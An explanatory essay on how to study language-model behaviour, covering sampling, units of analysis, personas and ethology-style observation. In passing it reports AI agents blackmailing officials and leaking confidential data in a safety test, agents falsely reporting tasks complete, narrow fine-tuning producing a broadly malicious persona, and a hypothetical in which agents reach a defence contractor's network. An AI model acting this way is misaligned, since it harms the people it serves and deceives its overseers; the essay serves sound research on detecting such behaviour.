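# Studying language model behaviour at the level of individuals and of populations

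## What a behavioural study of a language model records

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these programs on very large collections of writing, then offer them as chat assistants or as agents, in which software around the model lets it search the web, run code and send messages. A behavioural study examines such a system without looking at its internal computation. An experimenter gives it some text, records what it does, then changes the text or the situation and records again. What belongs in the record depends on what the system can do. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a plain model's behaviour as simply the text it produces. An agent's behaviour can also include the searches and commands it runs along the way, and studies differ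 in whether they count these steps or only the final result.

### How a model produces an answer

Strictly speaking, a language model is a single, very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, which then stay fixed while people use the model. A company can run the same model for many users at once.

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far, called the context, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The surrounding software then picks one token and adds it to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. A 300-token answer takes 300 rounds, and each round depends on the tokens that earlier rounds happened to produce.

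There are two common ways to pick. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, so that a token with a probability of 0.2 comes up about one time in five. A setting called temperature, T, controls how far the draw favours the leading tokens. If z(i) is the score of token i, then its probability is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are in play, and at T = 1 the first has a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the first to about 0.84, and doubling T to 2 brings it down to about 0.60. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. The weights are the same throughout, so a frequency that an experimenter reports for a model is always a frequency at some temperature.

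A session is one run of a model from a starting prompt, including everything in its context. Two sessions with an identical prompt can differ because each token is sampled at random. If one session draws "Yes" as its first token and the other draws "It", their contexts now differ, which changes the probabilities of later tokens, and the sessions can reach opposite conclusions. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but a commercial server may still produce different text, because tiny rounding errors can vary with how the server groups its requests. Van Duijn and colleagues also warn that models react strongly to details of a prompt that look irrelevant, such as word order or a comma, so two prompts that an experimenter regards as equivalent may not be.

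None of this leaves a trace in the model, because the weights do not change. The textbook describes a language model as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt and returns an answer. A session of this sort is stateless, meaning that it carries nothing over to the next one.

Chat assistants seem to remember the conversation because the software sends it again with each request. *MacBehaviour* (Duan, Li and Cai, 2024) shows this in its demonstration of a software package for running psychological experiments on language models. The demonstration tests whether a model guesses the gender of an invented name from its sound. The model completes "Although Pelcra was sick ..." and then "Because Steban was very careless ...", and the experimenter records whether it continues with "she" or "he". In one design, all the items share a conversation, so the request for the second item contains the first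 item, the model's answer to it and the new sentence, in that order. In the other design, each item starts a new conversation, so the model receives the sentence about Steban without the earlier item or its answer.

A session has access only to the text in its own context, even if another session is running on the same weights at the same time. Some products store notes and copy them into later sessions, which are then no longer stateless. A hundred items in separate conversations give a hundred sessions with one answer each, while a hundred items in one conversation give a single session whose later answers may depend on its earlier ones. Duan and colleagues complain that research teams often fail to report how they set up the context, which makes their results hard to compare.

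### A hundred sessions, one question each

Suppose an experimenter starts a hundred sessions of one model with the same prompt. In each session, the model gets one question with two possible answers, A and B, and writes out some reasoning before it answers. It answers A in seventy sessions and B in thirty.

The sessions may all have been alike, each still having a 70 per cent chance of answering A after the reasoning was written, whatever the reasoning contained. Or they may have differed, with the reasoning making A practically certain in seventy of them and B practically certain in the other thirty.

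The total fits both accounts equally well. Each session has its own chance, p, of answering A. If an experimenter takes one answer from each session, the chance that a given answer is A equals the average of p over all the sessions that the prompt could have produced. That average is 0.7 whether the sessions are alike, with p = 0.7 in every one, or divided, with p equal to 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The number of A's in a hundred sessions therefore follows the same binomial distribution under both accounts, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of about 4.6. A population in which half the sessions have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.5 would produce that distribution too.

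Even ten thousand fresh sessions, with one answer from each, would give a very precise average but leave the spread of p unknown. To estimate the spread, the experimenter needs more than one answer from the same session.

If the answer is the first token after an identical prompt, every session has the same context and therefore the same probabilities. Sessions can have different probabilities only if something already differs between them when they answer, such as the reasoning they have just written, an earlier conversation, or a persona (a recognisable character the model has taken on in the session).

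The difference matters in practice. Suppose an engineer asks the model to help hide a fault from a safety inspector, where A is refusing and B is helping. If the sessions are alike, and the first answer does not shift the odds, an engineer who gets help and asks again in the same session has a 70 per cent chance of being refused. If the sessions are divided, that chance is almost zero. It then makes sense for the developer to look for the thirty sessions that help and shut them down. If the sessions are alike, there is no such group to find, and only a change to the model or the prompt would work.

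### Claims about populations and claims about individuals

A population-level claim is about how behaviour is distributed across many sessions, agents or models, such as "this model answers A in 70 per cent of sessions". An individual-level claim is about how one identified subject behaves or changes, such as "this session, having answered A, will answer A again".

Much safety testing aims at population-level claims. In an experiment that van Duijn and colleagues recount, Lynch and colleagues (2025) placed models from several developers in an invented company, with access to e-mail and sensitive information. They gave the models harmless business goals and then put them under pressure, for instance by having the company change direction. In some cases, models from every developer turned to malicious behaviour, such as blackmailing officials or leaking confidential material to competitors.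 A developer wants to learn from such a test how often the model resorts to blackmail under these conditions. Even a low rate matters, since one in 10,000 means a hundred cases for every million sessions. But the rate describes runs of that scenario, and applying it to ordinary use requires a further argument about how similar the two are.

An individual-level claim becomes relevant once an agent has a history. The textbook's other example is a live trial by Shapira and colleagues (2026), who gave autonomous agents lasting memory, e-mail and chat accounts, and the ability to run commands on a computer. Twenty researchers interacted with these agents over two weeks, sometimes trying to make them misbehave. Some agents disclosed confidential information to strangers. In several cases, an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. The person responsible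 for one of these agents needs to know whether that particular agent, with what is now in its memory, will do the same next week. The failure rate across all agents built on the same model gives at most a starting guess, and a handful of incidents, however well documented, is not enough to estimate that rate.

### From ethology to machine behaviour

Biologists have long studied subjects that cannot explain themselves. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, began by watching animals and recording what they did, and later moved on to experiments. The field's founders, Karl von Frisch, Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen, shared a Nobel Prize in 1973 for their work.

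The link to AI came partly through the friendship between Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist, and Iain Couzin, who studies the collective behaviour of animals. Rahwan told Quanta Magazine (*Iyad Rahwan Is the Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, 2019) that he began to wonder why Couzin was not studying online bots and why only computer scientists studied algorithms. He gathered 22 colleagues from biology, economics, psychology, computer science and other fields, and they proposed a new discipline. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) defined it as the scientific study of intelligent machines as a class of actors with their own patterns of behaviour and ecology, whereas engineers had treated them as artefacts.

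"Machine Behaviour" gives three reasons for studying how algorithms behave. Algorithms already set prices, rank news and inform parole decisions. Many are too complex to analyse from their code, even where the owner discloses it. Their effects on people are also hard to foresee. The paper objects that the people who built the machines did most of this work, with little training in experimental method and with benchmarks that served to improve a score. A benchmark for a driverless car measures whether it gets through bad weather, while a behavioural study would also measure how aggressively it overtakes.

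Rahwan and colleagues took from Tinbergen four questions to ask of any behaviour. These can be applied to a later case, a chat assistant that agrees too readily with its users. Mechanism concerns what in the context triggers the agreement and how the model computes it. Development concerns how training produced the habit. Function concerns why the behaviour persists, perhaps because people enjoy agreement and return to the product. Evolution concerns what the assistant inherits from earlier systems through reused data, code and methods. Rahwan and colleagues saw a large difference between the evolution of machines and that of animals, since a software update can spread one change to millions of cars at once.

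"Machine behaviour" proposed two kinds of study for individual machines. A within-machine study follows one machine through different conditions to find what stays constant. A between-machine study compares several machines in the same condition. The paper's examples were systems such as pricing algorithms, advertising platforms and search-and-rescue drones, where it was fairly clear what counted as one machine.

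Chat models then gave researchers a subject that, unlike an animal, takes written instructions and answers in prose. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) credit Rahwan's group with the turn to ethology but argue that language can enhance or replace its comparatively simple methods. They favour the design of a psychological experiment, in which the researcher reasons that a subject with capacity X should do Y and a subject without it should do Z, then adds controls to exclude other explanations of Y. They point out that users encounter a system through its behaviour, and that outsiders can study behaviour even in commercial models whose inner workings are secret. They are much warier of questioning a model about itself. Answers to personality or morality questionnaires shift so easily with the prompt that Hagendorff and colleagues would ascribe a result to a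 model under a specific system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts at the start of a session) rather than to the model in general.

By 2026 the programme had a large literature and some persistent problems. The survey by van Duijn and colleagues finds impressive performance in most areas of social behaviour, but much of it breaks down when experimenters alter the test slightly. Scores also do not always measure what their names suggest. In a study of *taarof*, the Persian ritual of offer and refusal, a model's responses scored 84.5 per cent for politeness on a standard measure, but only 41.7 per cent were culturally correct. A model's statements can also differ from its behaviour. GPT-4, now an old model, could predict that its partner in a coordination game would take turns, yet it kept choosing its own preferred option in every round. Many researchers expect memory and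 tools to make behaviour richer, but according to the textbook, the direct evidence is scarce and mixed.

Van Duijn and colleagues also observe that studies differ in their unit of analysis. Some test the bare model, while others test the model together with its software and stored notes, or a whole group of interacting agents. The choice of unit affects how to interpret the seventy-thirty split across a hundred sessions. The experimenter has measured one individual a hundred times if the unit is the model, but a hundred individuals once each if the unit is the session.

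## Choosing what counts as the individual

Whether a hundred sessions are one subject or a hundred is a case of what philosophers call the individuation problem. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe it as the problem of saying which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind. This is hard partly because a popular model holds many conversations at once, on machines in different places. Also, whatever answers at the start of a long conversation may not still be there at the end. The problem can arise even for someone who doubts that language models have minds. If they say, as shorthand, that a chatbot wants to please its users, they still have to decide which thing they are describing as having that want.

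Much of the recent debate uses a list of candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers drew up in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He asks what a user is talking to, and sets five requirements, which Beckmann and Butlin summarise. The candidate must do the processing that produces the replies (interactivity), and it must last through the conversation (persistence). Its apparent beliefs and desires must fit together (coherence), and it must count as having them under a theory (faithfulness). It must also be a single system (unity). The requirements can conflict. If a chatbot changes character halfway through a conversation, counting two individuals improves coherence but gives up persistence.

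Chalmers tries not to assume that any candidate has a mind. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition of a quasi-belief, which a system has if an observer can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. This definition is easy to satisfy, and Chalmers accepts that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment does so. Congdon objects that such a weak notion hardly separates a current model from ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s. Experimenters may find this weakness convenient, because they can say what a subject seems to want without first settling whether it wants anything.

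### The model and the machine

The model is the easiest candidate to re-identify, because a developer trains it, names it and runs the same weights in every session. But Chalmers rejects the model as the individual for three reasons. It is an abstract function, which could exist without anyone running it. It does not change during a conversation, whereas a conversational partner seems to. And it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Lederman, in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), agree with him about the inconsistency.

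Only the inconsistency should worry an experimenter much. Every test of a model involves running it, and a subject that stays the same is if anything easier to measure. Inconsistency is a matter of degree, and may be worse for some behaviours than for others. Congdon thinks only a few preferences hold across a whole model, such as support for animal welfare in Anthropic's Claude models.

A particular piece of hardware running the model has a definite location, but it rarely corresponds to a single conversation. A provider may process one message in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, and a single chip may work on several users' conversations in parallel. If the machine were the individual, this user would have spoken to three individuals, each of which was also handling other people's conversations. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts Chalmers's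 comparison with an Amazon shopping basket. Computers around the world may do the work behind the basket, but the shopper deals with one basket throughout. Derek Shiller (2025) similarly recommends identifying the pattern of activity first, then using it to determine which hardware belongs to it.

### The session and the thread

A session, which philosophers call a virtual instance, remains the same session whatever hardware runs it. Unlike the model, it has a history, because its context grows as the conversation goes on. The main difficulty is that one conversation can involve more than one model. Some services send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons at length. If a session must use the same weights throughout, each switch between models starts a new session, even though the user sees a single conversation.

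Chalmers therefore prefers the thread. In the definition Congdon quotes, a thread is a series of instances, each of which succeeds the last by receiving its conversational history as context. The abstract for his *Selfridge Lecture* at Lehigh University describes what users talk to as virtual entities tied to threads of conversational memory. This definition matches how people speak of "the conversation I had yesterday", but it allows a thread to split. If a service sends the same history to two servers and both continue it, both are successors, and the two resulting conversations have an equal claim to the same past.

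Congdon doubts that threads have much unity. In a mixture-of-experts model, different sets of weights handle different tokens. He also expects that text would still make sense if two companies' models alternated at every token, though he has not tried it. Beckmann and Butlin reply that tokens in a mixture-of-experts model take different routes through only part of the network, and that the components that pass information between tokens remain the same. Their reply does not cover alternation between separate models. If Congdon's guess is right, a coherent conversation does not prove that one continuing thing produced it. He proposes treating a single token, with the context and weights that produced it, as the individual, but such an individual would not last long enough to be studied twice.

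### What passes from one token to the next

Treating a session or a thread as the individual assumes that something persists from one reply to the next. The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies this in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025). His argument, as Beckmann and Butlin present it, relies on a common view of personal identity, on which a person persists because their memories, beliefs, desires and character carry over from one moment to the next. A language model computes each token in a separate round, and Birch holds that only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step of a conversation to the next. He considers this connection far too weak to sustain a single mind over time, and concludes that the persisting conversational partner is an illusion. He thinks that if anything here is conscious, the only plausible candidates are a single round of computation and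 the physical system that runs the model.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch has left out what happens inside the model. Each of its layers contains several attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier in the text. For every token, a head computes a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the information itself. The software stores both in the KV cache. At a later token, the head computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and adds the stored values to the current computation in proportion to how well their keys match. Beckmann and Butlin call these links between tokens attention streams.

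Some of what the streams carry looks like a plan. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." A pattern of internal activity that stood for the word "rabbit" appeared before the model began the new line, which ended in "rabbit". The plan therefore existed before the word was in the transcript, and it influenced the words that led up to it.

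Beckmann and Butlin also put a number on the connections. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the computation at token 101 draws on 8 heads in each of 80 layers, each reading from 100 earlier positions:

8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 streams.

Each stream carries a signal of 128 numbers, which makes about 8.2 million numbers for a single token.

The figure is evidence against the idea that the model starts every round with only a hundred bare words. It is much weaker evidence for psychological continuity, because it depends only on the model's design and the length of the text. A hundred random tokens would also give 64,000 streams, as would an untrained network of the same design. At token 201 there would be 128,000, whatever the conversation was about. The count doesn't show how many of these streams affect the next word or carry anything like a memory. Beckmann and Butlin call the scale only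 a first indication, and the rabbit example supports their case better.

Beckmann and Butlin's own discussion of servers complicates their argument. When a conversation moves to a new server, the provider usually leaves the cache behind because storing and sending it takes a lot of resources. The new server rebuilds the cache by running the model over the transcript again, which engineers call pre-filling. With the same weights, this recreates practically the same internal states, including plans such as the one in the rabbit example. The transcript and the weights, the two things Birch allowed, are therefore enough to recover everything in the streams. Beckmann and Butlin have shown how much those two things produce together, which is easy to overlook in Birch's description, but they have not found a further link that is independent of them. They leave open whether the rebuilt states continue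 the old session or start a new one with a copied past.

A change of model is different because the new model cannot use the old cache, since keys and values only work with the weights that produced them. The new model has to process the transcript itself, and it may plan a different continuation. If the switch came just after "His hunger", Beckmann and Butlin suggest, the new model might well aim for "habit" instead of "rabbit". They take this as a reason to prefer the session to the thread, because a different set of mental states controls the conversation after the switch. The argument depends on the assumption that internal representations are what make a mind, so someone who cared only about whether the conversation stayed coherent could keep the thread.

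Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment that gives more direct evidence that the stored states affect behaviour, even when the text is the same. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, had come to describe itself as a conscious being. They altered the cache at the positions of the assistant's own past words and left the text unchanged. When they then asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten with the original cache, and a language model ten times out of ten with the altered one. On twelve further questions, altering the cache lowered a score for how far the model had departed from the ordinary assistant from 5.5 to 2.1, on a scale from 0 to 9. They call the result preliminary, and it comes from one model. In ordinary use nobody edits the cache, so the stored states do not diverge from the text in this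 way.

Experimenters can use pre-filling without taking a position on what counts as the individual. If they have the weights, the sampling settings and the complete context, including any instructions or reasoning hidden from the user, they can restore a session as it was at any moment, apart from tiny rounding differences. They can also continue several copies of it under different conditions (forking), whereas an animal can be neither restored to an earlier state nor copied in this way.

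### Personas within and across sessions

A session can change character completely while its memory stays intact. Chalmers has received hundreds of e-mails from people who believe that a new being, which he calls Aura, has emerged from their long conversations with a chatbot. Lu and colleagues (2026) produced something similar on purpose, in work that Beckmann and Butlin describe. They had three open models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each role. Four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The main dimension ran from the ordinary helpful assistant to figures such as demons and nomads. In a conversation that gradually turned to the Qwen model's own experience, the model's activity drifted away from the assistant end and it began generating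 claims that it was conscious. When the researchers kept the activity near the assistant end, the model stopped behaving like Aura.

One could treat the individual as the stretch of a session in which a single persona is active, so this conversation contained two successive individuals. Each would then have fairly coherent values. This also fits the method of Goldstein and Lederman, who ascribe beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour they can predict well with a simple, coherent set of them, as long as this does not divide the system too finely. They apply the method to sessions, which they expect to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue any goals in the prompt. Beckmann and Butlin argue that a theory with personas would predict better, since that description gives no reason to expect Aura. They seem right about Aura, but they do not measure how well the two theories predict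 behaviour, and every extra persona makes the theory less simple.

If a session is divided in this way, the new persona has access to everything the old one said and did, so it would be an individual that starts with somebody else's memories. Beckmann and Butlin cite Phineas Gage, a railway worker who became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod went through his head. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but the usual view is that the same person survived with a changed personality. Beckmann and Butlin also found that the persona's characteristic activity was present while the Qwen model wrote its replies and absent while it read the user's messages. A persona would therefore have to exist on and off, or else continue in the sense that the model is ready to return to it.

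A persona might also be one individual across many sessions. Suppose a user's account disappears, and the user opens a new one and coaxes the same model back into being Aura. Beckmann and Butlin find it natural to say that the user has, to some extent, got Aura back. The individual would then be the set of mechanisms in the model that produce Aura's behaviour, across all the sessions in which they are active. But the new Aura remembers nothing of the old one, and two Auras can hold contradictory beliefs at the same time because their users have told them different things.

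This view requires personas to have boundaries, and the evidence that they do is limited. Training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it broadly malicious. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on texts about extreme sports shifted in closely related internal directions, as if both had arrived at the same "evil" persona. There are also signs that models settle into the assistant persona, and perhaps into Aura, and are then hard to move out of it. This evidence covers three personas at most and comes from a handful of studies. The low number of dimensions is only weak evidence for boundaries, because points can be spread evenly over a flat surface. If personas blend into one another, experimenters can still study them but will have to decide where one ends and the next begins.

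In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) distinguishes a character from whatever has it. Regular users sometimes feel that an unfamiliar text is typical of Claude without knowing which model or session wrote it, and the text may even be a human parody. Loi compares this to recognising David Gilmour's style in an unknown guitar solo. The style is real enough for other guitarists to imitate, and nobody has to think of it as an individual. He argues that a character and its bearer need not persist together, since a new session can have the familiar character without any of the old memories, and a long session can lose the character and carry on.

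Nobody yet knows how good people are at this. They may be reacting to the brand name or to a few pet phrases. Loi proposes removing both, showing people answers from unfamiliar tasks, and checking whether they agree with one another and can predict new cases, but he has not run the test. Success would show that there is a stable character to recognise, but not that two texts came from the same subject, just as two solos in Gilmour's style could come from different guitarists.

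### Agents with a memory

A persistent agent combines a model with tools and stored memory, so it can continue next week from where it stopped. It is often also what people interact with in practice, as in the trial by Shapira and colleagues. Its weakness as a choice of individual is that all its parts are replaceable. A developer can put a new model behind the same memory, copy the memory into a second agent, or let several agents write to the same notes.

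*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives an example, set in 2030, in which it is hard to say how many AI agents were involved. A user lets Claude improve a slow home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a network service that runs on GPT-7, sends out a group of small Qwen agents and coordinates with the user's Alexa. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and the other systems all maintain that they stayed within their instructions. There may have been eighteen Claude agents, each with its own task and memory, or only one, or all the systems may have worked together closely enough to count as a single agent.

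Arbel and colleagues think that the law needs two kinds of identity for AI agents. Thin identity connects each action to a human who can answer for it. Thick identity picks out the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals. The law would need thick identity to punish or reward an agent directly, since a penalty on the wrong agent deters nobody. They propose creating this unit as an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It would have to put a secure digital certificate on every legal act, so that its owners could be traced. The claim that it would have coherent goals rests on a prediction about a future market. They expect AIs in charge of such a company to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and badly organised companies to run out of money.

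### A test that leaves the metaphysics open

These authors disagree partly because they want the answer for different purposes. Christopher Register (2025), for instance, looks for coherent desires because he wants to know which AI systems could have interests that others might harm. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) argue that one can count language models at different levels in different contexts. Murray Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), as Beckmann and Butlin read it, makes a similar suggestion about what a model's "I" refers to. Asking a model what it is would not settle the question. Douglas and colleagues (2026) describe six things that an AI could take itself to be, including its weights, its current instance and its character, and test whether models can adopt these identities. But Loi points out that a model can adopt an identity without that identity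 being the true one.

An experimenter can follow Jones and colleagues in choosing the candidate that suits the claim, if the study can support it. Three questions help check whether it can.

- **Can the experimenter measure it twice?** A single answer cannot separate a lasting tendency from a lucky draw.
- **Does it carry state from one measurement to the next?** If it does not, it cannot learn from the first measurement or react to it, and the order of the answers means nothing.
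- **Can the experimenter treat it separately from the others?** If a treatment given to one also reaches its neighbours, a comparison between them will mislead.

| Candidate | Measure it twice? | Carries state? | Treat it separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes, in any number of sessions, while the version stays the same | No, the weights stay fixed | Yes, by further training of one model and not another; a prompt affects only one session |
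| Physical machine | Only with control of the hardware | Only the temporary caches of the conversations it is running | Only with control of the hardware |
| Session | Yes, with a further question in the same conversation | Yes, in its context | Yes, each session can have its own prompt |
| Thread | Yes, while the conversation continues | The transcript passes on, but a new model rebuilds the internal states | Yes, though a change of model is itself a treatment |
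| Persona within a session | Yes, if a separate check shows that the persona is still active | Yes, but it shares the context with any other persona in the session | Only partly, since what one persona hears stays in the context for the next |
| Persona across sessions | Yes, with a rule for which sessions count | No | Only partly, since personas share the model's weights |
| Persistent agent | Yes, even weeks apart | Yes, in its stored memory | Yes, if it does not share memory or exchange messages with the others |

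A candidate that carries no state between measurements can still be treated as the individual, but this limits what the study can claim. A model carries no state, so repeated sessions can reveal its stable tendencies but not how it responds to its own past. Studies of sessions and persistent agents can also make claims about change, but the first measurement may affect the second. For example, a session that has refused a request has the refusal in its context and may refuse again partly to be consistent. Copying the session before the first question and asking each question in a separate copy avoids this, but the copies share one history, so counting them as unrelated sessions would overstate the evidence.

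Researchers who study personas need a rule for deciding when the same one is present, and the rule must not rely on the behaviour under study. If a researcher identifies the "evil" persona by its harmful answers and then reports that this persona gives harmful answers, the result is true by definition. Researchers would do better to identify the persona from its answers to unrelated questions, or from the model's internal activity if the weights are available, and then test it on behaviour they didn't use to identify it.

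In the experiment with a hundred sessions, the session is a suitable choice of individual, and the design's only flaw is that it measures each session once. A study of a persistent agent can fail less obviously. If the developer replaces the model behind the agent between the first and second weeks, the experimenter has measured one agent twice and two models once each. A change in behaviour could then come from the new weights or from what the agent stored in its memory during the week.

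## Observing models with the methods of ethology

After choosing an individual, an experimenter still has to find out what it ordinarily does, and outcome scores are a poor guide to this. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by listening and persuading, the other by making threats. A score based on the discount would be the same for both. They also cite a robotics study in which Seyde and colleagues (2021) limited a controller to full power or none. It matched ordinary controllers on standard benchmarks, but running a real machine this way could damage it.

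An agent that repairs software might sometimes report that a repair works without having run the tests, much as some agents in the trial by Shapira and colleagues reported unfinished tasks as complete.

### Tinbergen's four questions

Tinbergen's *On aims and methods of ethology* (1963) sets out four questions about an animal's behaviour: its mechanism, development, function and evolution. Rahwan and colleagues later applied them to machines. If a chaffinch sings in spring, the mechanism might be the effect of longer days on its hormones, and the development includes learning from adults when it was young. The function might be to attract a mate, and the evolution is how the song arose among the bird's ancestors. Tinbergen took three of the questions from the biologist Julian Huxley and added development.

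The question of mechanism is the easiest to apply to models. An experimenter can delete one line from the agent's context, such as a note that the repair is urgent, and rerun the session to see whether the agent still makes the unverified claim.

Which process counts as development depends on whether the individual is the model or the session. If it is the model, training is its development. If it is the session, training ended before the individual existed and every other session of the model shares the result, so training looks more like the genes a chick hatches with. In that case, the session develops as its context grows.

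Training only loosely resembles the evolution of a species. Evolution needs many individuals that vary and reproduce, whereas most training repeatedly adjusts a single set of weights to reduce a computed error. Reinforcement learning comes closer because the developer samples many answers and strengthens the tendencies behind those that earn a high reward, but it selects among answers rather than among models that reproduce. Descent is also less clear among models, because a developer may train a new version from scratch, partly on text that a competitor's model wrote. A habit can therefore pass between different companies' models even if they share no weights.

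Of the four questions, function probably fits models least well, since a session leaves no offspring. The unverified claim could persist because a grader rewarded confident reports during training, because the developer released whichever version scored best, or because customers prefer an agent that sounds sure of itself. These pressures can favour different behaviour, so a researcher who says that a habit "has a function" should say which one they mean. The habit may also be a by-product that none of them favours.

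The four questions are still useful because they keep people from treating compatible answers as competing explanations. For example, a note about urgency can trigger the claim even if rewards in training produced the habit.

An earlier attempt to bring this approach to language models came from AI safety. *Studying The Alien Mind* (Feuillade--Montixi, 2023) proposed exploring a model's cognition from the top down, through its behaviour. The post was part of a series, *Large Language Model Ethology*, which grew out of SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Feuillade--Montixi meant the series to suggest research directions and did not claim to lay rigorous foundations. Feuillade--Montixi later added that about 80 per cent of the series remained unpublished because it was not good enough, and promised further posts based on work from 2024 and 2025. The agenda is therefore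 mostly of historical interest, and researchers who want a procedure will get more from the older literature on animals.

### From reading to an ethogram

Konrad Lorenz wanted observation to begin without a hypothesis. In his method, as Brigandt describes it in *Gestalt Experiments and Inductive Observations*, the observer watches animals in their natural environment, makes qualitative observations instead of measurements, and leaves no feature out in advance. With the repair agent, this could mean reading fifty complete transcripts and taking notes before deciding what to count. Nobody reads entirely without expectations, but choosing the transcripts at random helps, because a reader who starts with the failures will end up with a list of the ways the agent fails.

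The notes then become an ethogram, a defined list of the behaviours that the subject shows. Each definition should let a coder decide from the record alone whether the behaviour occurred. "The agent lies about its tests" is a bad definition because the coder would have to know what the agent believed. "The agent states that the repair works, and the log shows no test run" is much better. The categories should also be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that every segment fits exactly one. For the repair agent, they might be reading, editing, testing, a verified report, an unverified report, and other. Cutting the transcript at every command or message limits most segments to one behaviour.

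Some behaviours need much longer definitions. *Value Leakage* (2026) contains a prompt for coding whether a model shows awareness of being tested. The prompt uses a graded scale, counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test", and excludes remarks that the model does not connect with being tested. It also counts comments about a "sandbox" or a "simulated environment". This could produce false positives with coding agents, since developers often run them in a sandbox and an agent may just be describing where it is.

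Researchers can also share an ethogram, which may cover a single subject, like the one for the agent Eko, or agents in general. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, built a general one with 10 actions such as planning and retrieval, 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. They began with a theoretical framework and 565 sentences in which published papers described what agents do. This gives researchers a common vocabulary, but it isn't the same as watching agents. The sentences could not supply a behaviour that no paper had described, and they carry over any confusion between behaviours in the papers. For instance, the papers often used "learning" and "reflecting" interchangeably, though Gao and colleagues kept the two apart.

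### Choosing a sampling rule

Researchers have to make their question precise before choosing what to sample. *Observational Study of Behavior* (Altmann, 1974) shows that "Are males more aggressive than females?" can mean several things, including who starts more fights and whose acts are more often aggressive. Questions about models can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose model X writes ten reports per session, three of them unverified, and model Y writes two, one of them unverified. X writes more unverified reports per session, but a given report from Y is more likely to be unverified (50 per cent against 30).

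Altmann also separates events, which the observer counts, from states, which have a duration. Starting a test is an event, and testing is a state. Time in a transcript can be measured in seconds, tokens or turns, so a researcher who reports the share of time an agent spends testing has to say which unit they used.

Four of Altmann's sampling rules are especially useful here.

| Rule | With animals | With transcripts | Needs an identifiable individual? |
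|---|---|---|---|
| Ad libitum | Note whatever seems worth noting | Save whichever transcripts look interesting | No |
| Focal-animal | Follow one animal and record all its behaviour from a set list | Follow one session or persistent agent and code every listed behaviour | Yes, for as long as the observation lasts |
| All-occurrences | Record every instance of a few behaviours in the whole group | Search all the logs for every instance of a few behaviours | Not for the group's rate, but yes for saying who did it |
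| Scan | At set moments, record what each animal is doing | At set moments, record what each running session is doing | No |

Most people first learn about a model's behaviour through ad libitum sampling, from transcripts that somebody found striking. Altmann accepts this method for finding ideas and recording rare events, but not for comparing frequencies, because observers are more likely to record conspicuous behaviour. Choosing when to stop observing can also introduce a bias. Altmann describes baboon data with a peak in social behaviour at midday, which may have appeared because the observers took their break when little was happening. A researcher who stops reading dull transcripts halfway through can bias their data in the same way.

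Focal-animal sampling is usually Altmann's first choice, since it gives rates, durations and the order of events. It also takes the observer to places where nobody would otherwise have looked. It works only if the observer can keep track of the subject. Where field researchers can't recognise individuals, Altmann suggests picking a visible animal at random and following it for as long as possible, though this gives no information about lasting differences between animals. Logs without stable agent names have the same limit, because a researcher can follow one session to its end but can't tell whether a later session belongs to the same persistent agent.

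Focal sampling also requires a choice between observing more individuals and observing each one more often. Altmann mentions observing five males twenty times each, twenty males five times each, or a hundred males once each. The last design left the seventy-thirty split unexplained because each male was observed only once.

All-occurrences sampling works in the field only if visibility is excellent and the behaviour is conspicuous and not too frequent. Visibility and frequency matter less when software can search millions of transcripts, but it still matters whether the behaviour is conspicuous. File deletions are easier to find than claims of success, because a deletion command leaves a definite trace, while an agent can claim success in many different words.

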